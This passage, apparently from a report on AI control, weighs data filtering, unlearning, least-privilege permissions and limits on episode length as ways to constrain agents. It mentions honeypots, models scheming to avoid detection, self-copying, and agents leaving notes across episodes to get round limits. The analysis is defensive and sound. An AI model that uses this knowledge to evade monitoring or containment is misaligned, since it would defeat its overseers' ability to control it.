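| Designing dangerous viruses | Fairly easy | Some medical research |
| Hacking | Partly, though it overlaps with programming | Finding and fixing software flaws |
| Persuasion | Very hard | Sales, management, teaching, customer service |
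| Long-term planning | Very hard | Almost any large project |
| Strategic awareness | Only some of it, such as facts about AI testing | Business strategy, politics, AI safety research |

Even with a perfect classifier, filtering would not fully remove the ability to plan, because models also learn it by practising long tasks during reinforcement learning. A developer can't give up that practice without making the agent much less useful. Unlearning isn't a good substitute, because there is no separate body of planning knowledge to suppress, and the model uses the same ability to schedule a factory's repairs and to schedule a break-in.

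Filtering training data might remove only part of a model's strategic awareness. Rathi and Radford suggest limiting a model's ability to scheme by filtering out text about how developers test and monitor AI. This could include descriptions of honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems that nobody is watching. A model that knew less about these tests might be worse at avoiding detection, but it could still work out from ordinary knowledge about computers that more computing power would help with its task. A model used for AI safety research would also need the removed text.

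The strongest results therefore concern knowledge whose removal does a great deal to prevent mass harm but less to prevent lasting power. A system that can't design a virus can still make money, persuade people and copy itself. Removing one of those abilities would do more to limit what an agent could achieve alone, though the agent might hire someone who had it. No comparable result exists for persuasion or planning, and one is unlikely without a large loss of usefulness because of how models learn these abilities.

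### Limiting what one episode can reach

A company can leave every ability in the model and control which ones the model can use. An agent that reads invoices doesn't need a way to contact strangers, and one that answers customers doesn't need the bank password. Security engineers call giving each program only the access its task requires "least privilege".

This approach has a large practical advantage over filtering, because a company can apply it to a model somebody else trained and change the restrictions in an afternoon. It can also target specific combinations, which is useful because most of the 15 pairs formed by the six jobs at the start of this report are harmless. A company might let the model use the ledger and the server logs in one episode, but never let it use the ledger, read private messages and write to people outside the company in the same episode.

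Suppose one episode checks a supplier's invoice and another pays it. If the first can pass on only an amount, an account number and an invoice number, it has little room to convey anything else. Cicero's lists of orders connected its negotiator and planner in a similar way. But when the supplier writes to say its bank has changed, the second episode can't read the letter or ask whether it is genuine. Someone has to handle the exception or allow the first episode to pass on more information.

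These exceptions are the main drawback of tight permissions. If an agent does 200 jobs a day and 15% of them need access it doesn't have, an employee who takes five minutes to approve each request will spend two and a half hours a day on them. Broader permissions that cut the share to 3% would reduce this to half an hour. Permissions tend to grow because the company saves two hours every day by broadening them, while tighter permissions protect against an incident that might never happen.

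Limiting how long an episode lasts may sacrifice less capability than it seems. A limit of 10 million tokens would have prevented every complete attack on AISI's Last Ones range up to July 2026, while putting only about 8% of AISI's isolated tasks out of the agents' reach. But the limit has to change as models become more efficient, and it rules out the long projects that companies increasingly want agents to do. It also fails if the agent can leave notes for its next episode.

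Permissions are weaker than filtering in one way, because they leave the model able to hack and persuade, the two abilities most useful for getting around the controls. A bookkeeping agent without these abilities would be much easier to contain, even if it planned very well. This suggests that a developer who can remove only one ability from an agent should consider removing its hacking ability before its knowledge of more obviously frightening subjects, at least if the agent's job involves no programming.
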